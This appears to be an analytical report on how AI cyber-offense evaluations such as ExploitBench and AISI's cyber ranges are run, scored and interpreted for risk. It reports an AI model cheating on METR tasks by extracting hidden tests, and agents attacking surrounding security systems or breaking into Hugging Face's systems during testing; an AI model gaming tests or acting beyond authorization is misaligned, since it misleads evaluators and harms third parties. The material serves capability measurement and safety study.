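|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main arm | 13 of 41 | 0 | $51 | 29% |
| Coaching | 22 of 41 | 0 | $67 | 34% |
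| Codex | 20 of 41 | 1 | $10 | 33% |

Lee and Brumley's leaderboard also lists Codex with coaching, at 41%. In that set-up, GPT-5.5 took control of a second flaw. In an Anthropic post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out that the only model besides Mythos Preview to achieve arbitrary code execution (ACE) needed a proprietary scaffold.

The single ACE in the table could be luck. One of GPT-5.5's main-arm attempts at the same flaw had already earned every flag except ACE, so the Codex run added only the last step. The rise from 13 flaws to 20 or more is harder to explain by chance. Still, whether GPT-5.5 appears able to take over V8 depends on the setup, since it did so once with Codex and never in the main arm.

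Coaching doesn't help every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained some control inside the sandbox on 16 flaws without coaching but only eight with it, partly because failed connections to the model ended about three times as many of its attempts early. Mythos Preview's ACE results fell from 18 to 16 with coaching. Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's earlier model, improved, gaining some control inside the sandbox on three flaws, up from none. Lee and Brumley use the uncoached main arm for their headline results because a coached score partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

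### CAISI's version of ExploitBench

CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, a software package for running AI evaluations, and turned on coaching. The leaderboard's coached scores are therefore the closest comparison to CAISI's results.

| Model | Leaderboard, with coaching | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 69% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 40.7% |

Mythos Preview leads by 35 percentage points on the leaderboard and by 16.5 in CAISI's results, or about 254 and 116 points on the scale of CAISI's charts. Switching between these two versions of the benchmark changes the lead by about 138 points, more than the ±114 calculated earlier for the effect of chance on a score from 41 tasks.

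Neither CAISI nor Lee and Brumley explain the difference, but it has several possible causes. CAISI tested GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, while Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's general service, where refusals may have lowered the model's score. The scoring may also differ. According to Epoch AI, a model that achieves ACE on a flaw gets all 16 flags for it. CAISI describes its score only as the share of flags captured. If it doesn't apply the ACE rule, Mythos Preview would get no credit for any flags it skipped on the way to ACE. The two groups may also have tested different versions of Mythos Preview.

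Whatever the cause, scores from CAISI and the leaderboard can't be reliably compared with each other. CAISI's own scores put Kimi K3 about nine points behind GPT-5.5. Comparing Kimi K3's 32% from CAISI with GPT-5.5's 29% from the leaderboard would put Kimi K3 ahead instead.

### Longer runs

A model that runs out of tokens fails the task even if it was making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment by AISI and Irregular to find out how often this happens. Each ran models on some of its private cyber tasks with much higher limits than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. They compared models released before November 2025 with those released that month. Because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, AISI also gave models a tool that condensed their earlier work.

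Success rates kept rising as token budgets grew. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as failures. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did, so a small budget can make a new model look closer to its predecessors than it is.

In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, which is 4.6 doublings at about 5.4 percentage points each. On CAISI's scale, that increase equals about 360 points, slightly more than the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading US models on ExploitBench. The example is hypothetical, but it shows how much the budget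 could affect results on hard tasks.

AISI had enough attempts to show that longer runs help, but too few to estimate success rates precisely. It also couldn't separate the models' contribution from the scaffolds'. The benefit of longer runs may be particular to hacking, since AISI notes that results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggest that some software engineering tasks don't show it.

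A single long run is fairly inexpensive. AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. Testing becomes expensive when long runs are repeated over many tasks.

Budgets are also hard to compare because evaluators count differently. For CTF-Archive, CAISI allows 1 million "weighted" tokens. Text that the model writes counts in full, new text that it reads counts at 23%, and everything it reads, including the history it rereads at each turn, counts at 2%. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 1 million are new:

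0.3 + (0.23 × 1) + (0.02 × 20) = 0.93 million weighted tokens

The agent is just within CAISI's limit, but an evaluator who counts every token equally would say that it had used 20.3 million.

Other benchmarks limit time or turns instead. ExploitGym's standard limit is two hours, and Lee and Brumley note that some models fit about eight times as many turns into that time as others. A model on slow or busy servers gets less done in two hours, however skilled it is. ExploitBench avoids this by limiting turns, but a model that reasons more per turn then uses more compute under the same limit.

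### One attempt or several

The rule for combining attempts can change a score as much as the budget does. Lee and Brumley's paper reports the best of three attempts, while their leaderboard averages over attempts, as Epoch AI explains. A flag that a model has a 30% chance of earning in each attempt adds 30% of its value to the average but 66% (1 − 0.7³) to the expected best-of-three score. Mythos Preview achieved ACE on 18 flaws under the best-of-three rule, typically succeeding in two of the three attempts, so a single attempt at each would have given about 12.

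According to Epoch AI's list of cyber benchmarks, AISI scores its CTFs by the average success rate of single attempts, while OpenAI more generously counts a cyber range as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones (TLO), a cyber range, in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, it would have an 81% chance of passing under OpenAI's rule (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

Both kinds of score are useful, because an attacker who can try again with little effort or risk will care about the best of many attempts, while one who expects to lose access after the first mistake will care about the chance of success on a single attempt.

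### Safeguards on or off

For the joint assessment, CAISI and AISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, such as filters and monitoring. The institutes tested Kimi K3 on a copy that someone else hosted. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI left on every model's model-level safeguards, which are the refusals the model learned in training.

The conditions therefore differed between the models, but this is appropriate for measuring maximum ability. If a filter had blocked a US model halfway through an exploit, the model's score would have dropped for a reason unrelated to skill. Maximum ability matters when attackers might get around the filters or steal the weights, and when a developer gives trusted customers a less restricted version. For an open-weight model, it matters to everyone because users can remove the safeguards.

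A model may help the public far less than it helped its testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench without its production safeguards. According to The Next Web (2026), the public version refuses even to write a proof-of-concept exploit. A customer who ran the same benchmark might therefore get a score near zero.

In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested whether models will keep working on an exploit, separately from the main ExploitBench score, which measures how far they get. It gave ten ExploitBench tasks to the versions of models that the public uses and counted how many messages, out of 300, each model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused.

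### Do standard set-ups underestimate open-weight models?

Evaluators usually run every model in a similar scaffold. A model that behaves unusually may score poorly there because of problems that a determined user would soon fix, such as needing more tokens than the limit allows or losing track of its work in long sessions. This objection is especially strong for open-weight models, because users can change almost everything about how the models run.

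In its study of open-weight models, AISI wrote that its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" their maximum capability, because AISI had made no special effort to improve their performance. CAISI found a small effect of this kind in mathematics, where GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

Purpose-built software may make a larger difference. NSFOCUS, a security company, put GLM-5.2 inside a system that follows procedures written by its own attack specialists and reported a score of 93.63% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. When it switched to the newer GLM-5.3, the score rose only to 95.02%. Yet GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Either the system accounts for much of the CyberGym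 score, or the benchmark leaves little room for a better model to score higher. In both cases, the 93.63% is a result for NSFOCUS's whole system and is weak evidence of what GLM-5.2 can do alone.

The usual argument for fixed test conditions is that they make scores comparable. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that its tight token limit and simple scaffold understate what models can do, but allow the institute to compare models over time. If evaluators tuned the set-up separately for each model, a higher score might only mean that they had worked harder on that model.

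Testing every model under identical conditions gives good support for a ranking under those conditions, but weaker support for a ranking by maximum ability, because the same conditions can help one model and hurt another, as coaching did with GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The best check is to change the conditions and see whether the ranking holds. AISI did this for token budgets. When it raised the limit on its narrow tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed-weight models as before. The tight limit alone is therefore unlikely to explain why GLM-5.2 trailed the leaders on those tasks. AISI did not report a similar check with different scaffolds.

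CAISI also tried to avoid handicapping GLM-5.2. It ran the model on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to rule out a faulty installation. CAISI describes no such check for Kimi K3, which it could not run on its own servers before the weights were released.

By a rough estimate, a better scaffold might raise Kimi K3's score by about seven points. With coaching on, Codex raised GPT-5.5's leaderboard score from 34% to 41%, and the same gain in log-odds would take Kimi K3 from 32% to about 39%. Kimi K3 would still be far behind the leading US models' 76%, and those models might improve with better scaffolds too. But the gain would be almost as large as Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2.

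### Why did GLM-5.2's score change?

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24.4% on the Kimi K3 chart that The Decoder reproduced, a difference of about 20 of the 656 flags. CAISI (2026) released the report on 17 July, only six days before the Kimi K3 assessment.

CAISI has not explained the rise. Besides changing the settings, it may have corrected the grading or switched from reporting the average of several attempts to reporting the best one. KrASIA's account of Z.ai's own results in August also lists GLM-5.2 at 24.4%. Z.ai may have reused CAISI's figure, so the exact match doesn't show that 24.4% is the more accurate score.

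The discrepancy affects how far ahead Kimi K3 appears to be. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, which is 7.8 points above GLM-5.2's later score and 10.8 points above the earlier one. The later score is the safer comparison because it appears in the same chart as Kimi K3's. If CAISI did change the test in July, part of the 10.8-point lead would come from that change.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

The same model name can refer to different versions, and their results can differ. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed the TLO range in three of ten attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in the model's development, which completed the same range in six of ten attempts.

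With ten attempts each, two equally good versions would fairly often differ by this much. If nine of the 20 attempts succeed, the newer version would get at least six of those successes by chance about 18% of the time. A real improvement is still the more likely explanation, because the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, the range that the earlier one had failed to complete. GPT-5.5's result on TLO also changed, from the two in ten Axios reported to three in ten in AISI's later post, which mentions no new version of that model.

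Epoch AI thinks confusion between checkpoints of Mythos Preview misled some of the people who argued that the model was no better than GPT-5.5. The early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, but the one Anthropic gave to its partners in Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software, was much stronger. Some of the comparisons also used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, which hid the difference.

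### A lower bound

Better conditions can reveal more ability, so a partial assessment gives a lower bound on what a model can do under the conditions the evaluator describes. Kimi K3 completed TLO once within 100 million tokens, and later tests with a different scaffold, a larger budget or better software can only add to what it has shown it can do. An average such as 32% is a less reliable lower bound, because lucky runs can raise it above the model's typical performance in the same set-up.

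Evaluators seldom measure how far a model's true maximum lies above the lower bound from a test. That would require raising the token budget until success rates leveled off, then repeating the test with several scaffolds. AISI stopped at 100 million tokens on TLO and thinks performance would probably have improved further with more, especially for recent models. Differences in scaffold and coaching alone raised GPT-5.5's score on ExploitBench from 29% in the main arm to 41% in the best set-up. Nobody has published a comparable range of scores for Kimi K3.

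## What do a failure, a success and a perfect score establish?

Kimi K3 completed the cyber range The Last Ones (TLO) once in ten attempts. That success proves that the model can finish the attack under CAISI's conditions, even though the other nine attempts failed. If all ten had failed, they would have shown only that Kimi K3 did not finish with that scaffold, token budget and number of tries.

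This asymmetry comes from what "can" means. A model can break into a network if it sometimes succeeds in at least one practical set-up, so a single success proves that it can. To prove that it can't, an evaluator would have to rule out every set-up that a user might try, including ones that nobody has built yet.

A success must be genuine to show that a model can do a task. METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Such cheating takes some hacking skill, but it isn't evidence that the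 model could do the task METR had set.

### What can zero out of 41 rule out?

Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution (ACE) on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Suppose it could do so on a share p of all similar flaws. Its chance of failing on all 41 would be (1 − p)⁴¹. If p were 2%, that would happen 44% of the time, so a zero would be unsurprising. The usual 95% limit is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

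(1 − p)⁴¹ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/41) ≈ 7%

The result is therefore compatible with any true rate up to about 7%. Dividing three by the number of tasks approximates this upper limit, so an evaluator would need to test about 300 flaws without a success to show that the rate was below 1%.

The 7% is a one-sided limit, because a rate can't be lower than zero. When a model succeeds some of the time, the true rate could be higher or lower than the observed one, so the usual interval allows 2.5% for error on each side. For one success in ten attempts, the low end is the rate at which a model would succeed at least once only 2.5% of the time. The high end is the rate at which it would succeed no more than once only 2.5% of the time:

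- 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.3%
- (1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 45%

| Result | Compatible true rates (95%) | What the rate describes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 41 flaws | 0% to 7% (one-sided) | Other V8 flaws of the same kind, with the same set-up |
| 1 of 10 attempts | 0.3% to 45% (two-sided) | More attempts at the same network, with the same set-up |
| 6 of 10 attempts | 26% to 88% (two-sided) | More attempts at the same network, with the same set-up |

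The last two intervals overlap, but one success in ten attempts is still noticeably different from six. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had seven successes in total, the chance that a particular one of them had at most one success would be about 3%.

All these calculations assume that the grading is correct, that the trials are independent, and that they are a fair sample of whatever the evaluator wants to describe. For ExploitBench, "similar tasks" means V8 flaws like the ones Lee and Brumley selected, with the same description, patch, scaffold and limits. The term excludes flaws in other programs and the same 41 flaws under better conditions.

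On Moonshot's in-house benchmark, Kimi K3 achieved ACE on a third of the tasks. If there were 21 tasks, even the low end of the 95% interval would be about 15%, twice the 7% limit from ExploitBench.

Repeated attempts at the same task don't broaden the sample. An evaluator who tries each of the 41 flaws three times has 123 attempts but still only 41 flaws, so dividing three by 123 would give far too low a limit for V8 flaws in general.

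### Floors and ceilings

A test has a floor effect when it is so hard that models of different ability all score zero. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved ACE on any of the 41 flaws, so this result can't show whether one is more capable than the other.

A ceiling effect is the reverse, and appears when models have saturated a test. In May 2026, the best model in Lee and Brumley's paper achieved ACE on 18 of the 41 flaws. Later that year, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had "saturated" ExploitBench with a score of 100%. On CAISI's kind of scale, neither a perfect score nor a zero gives a finite ability estimate.

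If GPT-6 Astra took over V8 in all 41 cases, the same arithmetic as before gives a lower limit of about 93% for its success rate on similar flaws. But OpenAI recorded a score of only 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned from published analyses of the older flaws, or the newer flaws may be harder. Either way, the newer flaws were not similar enough for the 93% limit to apply, even though the rebuilt benchmark followed the same plan.

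Two very different models can also look alike when both score near the maximum. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on sets of separate technical problems.

| Irregular's problem set | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

On network attacks, GPT-6 Astra could score at most six points higher than its predecessor, however much better it was. AISI later found a very large difference between the two models on its hardest range. The evasion scores are more informative because both models had plenty of room to do better. Their scores were nearly equal, which suggests that GPT-6 Astra had improved little at avoiding detection.

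Models keep reaching or nearing the maximum scores on benchmarks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, which sells AI-run security testing, told Axios that public cyber benchmarks were already "totally saturated" by the end of 2025. His judgment may not apply to ordinary models, because Armadin had given its agents extra training and human expertise. ExploitBench was still hard for nearly every model when it was published a few months later, but it didn't stay hard for long.

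### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

One way to reduce floor and ceiling effects is to test a model on tasks of varying difficulty and find how hard a task it can reliably complete. AISI did this in its May 2026 study of cyber "time horizons", measuring difficulty by the time a human expert needs.

AISI estimated how long each task in its narrow cyber suite would take a human expert. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then ran models on the tasks and used their success rates to estimate the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time. This length, called the model's horizon, was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The estimate applies to tasks that resemble those in AISI's suite, when the model has 2.5 million tokens for each.

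A common way to find such a horizon is to fit a curve in which the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount each time the task length doubles. Suppose a model succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, and its log-odds fall by 0.7 with each doubling. An 80% success rate has log-odds of ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39, so reaching it from 50% takes about two halvings of task length. The model's 50% horizon is then one hour, but its 80% horizon is only about 15 minutes.

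AISI fitted an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. A tenfold increase takes about 27 months at the first rate and about 16 at the second. When any one model was left out, the newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's results on software tasks.

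Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and the suite could no longer measure them well. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%. These two models hardly failed at any length AISI could test, so their horizons could be just past 12 hours or far beyond it. AISI's error bars for both models therefore extend a long way upward.

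A model could also solve all six tasks partly by luck. A model with a true success rate of 61% on such tasks would solve all six about 5% of the time. Without the results on shorter tasks, an evaluator would need to see 14 successes on long tasks and no failures to show that the rate was above 80%. AISI also had few human timings for its six longest tasks, so their lengths are uncertain.

The 2.5-million-token limit was partly meant to keep scores below the maximum. AISI says that without it, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons.

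AISI warned against reading any single benchmark result as a precise measure of AI capability. It was more confident about the direction and speed of change, which were consistent across models, methods and METR's independent data. That seems right, because the conclusion that time horizons were doubling in months rather than years doesn't depend on the handful of tasks that determine Mythos Preview's exact horizon.

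### How OpenAI's models solved AISI's hardest range

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that it expected to stay difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two models solved it in every run they completed.

The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the design, drawing on AISI's technical report. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review it. The network has three separately managed parts, for corporate work, administration and research. Its defenses include signed or encrypted internal traffic, security software on the machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

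Each model started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no login details. AISI gave it only the objective of taking control of the research section's Windows systems by recovering the scrambled form of the main administrator's password. Unlike TLO, the range had no route planted by its designers.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
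| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Luck can't explain the difference between the models, even though these counts are small. The same one-sided calculation as before gives a true success rate of at least 76% for 11 of 11 and at least 78% for 12 of 12. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate would be at most about 22%.

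The two newer models also worked in a way AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This makes it less likely that they succeeded by repeating known attacks from their training data.

The successes still apply only to the range as it ran, which was easier than AISI had intended. A misconfigured router let the models fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network, and so reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. AISI says the models in effect started from assumed compromise, as if they already had a foothold. The results are therefore good evidence that the models can take over such a network from a foothold, but much weaker evidence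 that they can get in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Other conditions limit the result. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same help. The range had automated security software, but no people or AI systems watching for intruders and responding to them. The runs therefore can't show whether the models would have stayed undetected in a company with an active security team, and Irregular's evasion scores give some reason to doubt that they would. The machines also lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details because it didn't work well in the simulation.

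The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. As Thesis9 points out, this gave the models fewer ways in but also less to navigate, so it could have made the task harder or easier.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures have limits too. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

### How much warning does a zero give?

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed on Zero Energy, but the next major version solved it every time. The earlier failure therefore did not establish that the range was well beyond OpenAI's models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

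Irregular had also judged that the abilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. That may still be true, since Zero Energy had a faulty router and one important protection switched off. But anyone who concluded from this judgment that well-defended networks were safe from the model would have been wrong about Zero Energy.

Sudden jumps like this are expected when a model has to complete many steps in a row. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, the model has the same chance of completing each one, and a single failure ends the attempt. The model's chance of finishing the attack is its chance of completing one step raised to the 20th power.

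| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing the attack | Chance of no successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |
| 80% | 4.0 | 1% | 87% |
| 90% | 7.9 | 12% | 21% |
| 95% | 12.2 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 18.0 | 82% | Almost 0% |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 50% to 80% has become much better, but it will probably still score zero in 12 attempts. A further rise from 80% to 99% takes it from almost never finishing to finishing most of the time. An evaluator who records only complete attacks can't tell whether a model that scored zero has a success rate of 50% or 80% per step.

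In real attacks, models can retry failed steps, and some steps are much harder than others. Retrying reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but a step that the model can't do at all makes the jump in its overall success rate more abrupt, because that rate stays at zero until the model learns to do the step.

Graded stages help with the first problem. In the table, average progress rises from one step to four while the number of complete attacks stays close to zero. TLO's step counts provided this kind of warning, since Opus 4.6 was already averaging 16 of 32 steps when Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. ExploitBench's flags can do the same for a single flaw, as when GPT-5.5 came one flag short of ACE before achieving it with Codex.

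Dividing a test into stages helps less when one hard step blocks the rest. The score doesn't show whether the model lacks a skill that will take years to develop or only needs a larger token budget. On Cooling Tower, a newer version of Mythos Preview got past the blocking step within about a month. An evaluator can learn more by giving the model the result of the blocked step and letting it continue. If the model then completes the rest, that one step accounts for the difference between a score of zero and a full attack.

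Scoring by stages also requires the evaluator to know the route in advance. AISI could number the steps in TLO because it had planted a path, but Zero Energy had no planted path. Giving marks for breaking into its outward-facing machines, for example, would have penalized any run that used the router fault to bypass them. An evaluator could instead record what the model controls at each point, such as its first corporate account or its first administrator's machine. Those milestones don't depend on the route, but a model may do hours of useful research before reaching the first one.

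## Can a narrow test show that a model is dangerous, or that it is safe to release?

A model can be very good at hacking and still do little damage. The damage depends on who uses it, how often, against which targets and with what result. Whoever decides on release has to weigh that expected harm against the burden of precautions, and a capability test provides only part of the evidence.

### From capability to risk

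*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) divides risk assessment into three standard parts, which are identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating how much damage it will do. An evaluator identifies a hazard by choosing a capability to test. The score helps estimate frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a tool that works, but it provides very little information about the damage.

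Suppose attackers launch 10,000 attacks a year and 5% succeed, which makes 500 successful attacks. A new model then doubles the chance of success for attacks that use it. The total rises to only 505 if attackers use the model in 1% of attacks, but to 750 if they use it in half, even though its benchmark score is the same in both cases.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Studies had found that language models could write effective phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint center recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts such attacks, recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free web address program. The difficulty of writing emails was therefore probably not what limited attackers. Fluency may even be the wrong thing to measure.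 Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write unconvincing emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

The phishing figures are limited evidence. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that attackers may just be adopting AI slowly, and the number of reported attacks doesn't show whether the emails became more effective. But the example shows why an evaluator needs to ask whether attackers would want the tool. They are more likely to adopt it if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many targets at once, requires little skill or helps them evade defenses. The harm will be greater if the tool enables new kinds of attack or lets people attack who couldn't before.

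Harm can also occur without an attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) discusses an incident in which AI agents taking the ExploitGym benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now plans both for people misusing a model and for the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorized. The second danger depends on how often the model oversteps its instructions, not on attackers' preferences. To measure this, OpenAI gave models very hard ExploitGym tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. An exploit-writing score would not have shown this difference.

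### Which stage of an attack would AI make cheaper?

Google DeepMind's framework bases its tests on what attackers do. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's threat analysts. Attackers typically used AI to help with tasks such as looking up known flaws, debugging scripts and making scam emails more persuasive, rather than to run the attacks. The records cover only what attackers tried with the models of the time.

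The framework has four steps:

1. Choose a set of typical attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven types, including phishing, malware and denial of service, which means overwhelming a website with traffic.
2. Find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, money or expertise. The paper used records of real breaches and experts' estimates of relative costs.
3. Test how much a model reduces the cost of those stages.
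4. Combine the reductions into a score for the whole set of attacks, much as an inflation index tracks the price of a basket of goods.

In an early trial, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 private challenges, including one of the 12 hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly let attackers work faster and at a larger scale. That finding describes models from early 2025, but the method also applies to newer ones.

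An average score can hide a large effect at one bottleneck. In the invented attack below, a skilled team needs 100 days without AI. Model A halves the time for three of the stages, and Model B helps with only one.

| Stage | Days without AI | With Model A | With Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 60 | 60 | 6 |
| Moving through the network | 15 | 7.5 | 15 |
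| Staying hidden and stealing data | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 46 |

Model A saves an average of 37.5% per stage and Model B only 22.5%, but Model B saves the team far more time overall. The other stages then become the bottleneck, and the attack would still take 40 days even if finding and exploiting a flaw took no time. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, similarly argues that if both sides can find flaws with AI, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills or insider access.

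A weakness matters more when the model has to work alone. Suppose an attack has four stages, and a model has a 95% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 2% chance of completing the fourth, staying hidden. It averages 72% per stage but completes the whole attack less than 2% of the time (0.95³ × 0.02). A model with a 60% chance at every stage has a lower average but completes the attack 13% of the time. If a skilled person takes over the fourth stage and always succeeds, the first model becomes the more dangerous of the two, because its attacks then succeed 86% of the time, compared with 22% for the second.

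In its December 2025 report on GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI reviewed past incidents and said that each severe incident of the kinds it studied had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid discovery. This supports the idea that one missing skill can prevent severe harm, but the three skills don't all have to come from the model.

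The step that limits an attack by Kimi K3 depends on the target. The model's failure to achieve arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench is somewhat reassuring for users of up-to-date browsers. Its one complete attack on a simulated network is more relevant to a company with unpatched machines and weak passwords.

### Novices with chatbots and with agents

The same hacking knowledge is more dangerous if unskilled people can use it. In RAND's first study, novices and more technical users, including some with a security background, had eight hours to attempt CTFs with leading chatbots from August 2025. Participants generally struggled even with the chatbots' help and almost never solved the harder challenges. RAND found no statistically significant benefit from AI, although this doesn't rule out a small one.

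RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The software solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and intervened only when a process got stuck.

With a chatbot, the user has to understand the advice, run the commands and work out what went wrong. An agent does these things itself, so the user's lack of skill matters much less. This is why RAND concluded that attacks that most people could not carry out in 2025 were now possible for anyone who could install Claude Code.

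RAND did not test this conclusion on a new group of novices, though the simple prompts make it plausible. The comparison also can't separate the effect of better models from that of agent software, because both changed between the two studies. One model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, so some solutions may have been easier than they looked. The challenges had no active defenders, and RAND notes that such tests also leave out the help AI gives to defense.

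The UK's cyber security agency, the NCSC, expects the spread of AI hacking tools to let more state and non-state groups break into systems. Open-weight models add to this concern because anyone can connect one to agent software. If evaluators test such a model only as a chatbot, they may find that it barely helps novices, but that result may no longer apply once someone builds an easy-to-use agent around it.

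### Did Mythos Preview live up to the claims?

Combining benchmarks with evidence from actual software can reduce the gap between test scores and the real world. Epoch AI did this for Mythos Preview in June 2026. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding flaws and exploiting them, and Epoch AI examined each skill separately.

An index combining about 15 exploit benchmarks put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (one to five). These intervals overlap, and much of Mythos Preview's jump came from four sources: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's cyber ranges, and a benchmark of flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). But Anthropic's own tests on real software also showed a jump. Mythos Preview often achieved arbitrary code execution, which earlier models had rarely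 done.

Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for detecting flaws in source code, so it counted flaws that organizations had published. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview to search their own software. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws published was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The increase in flaws found might reflect a better model or more searching. Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models. If companies tripled their spending on searches and found three times as many flaws, the new model might be no better at finding them than the old one. A fair comparison would give both models the same code and the same budget.

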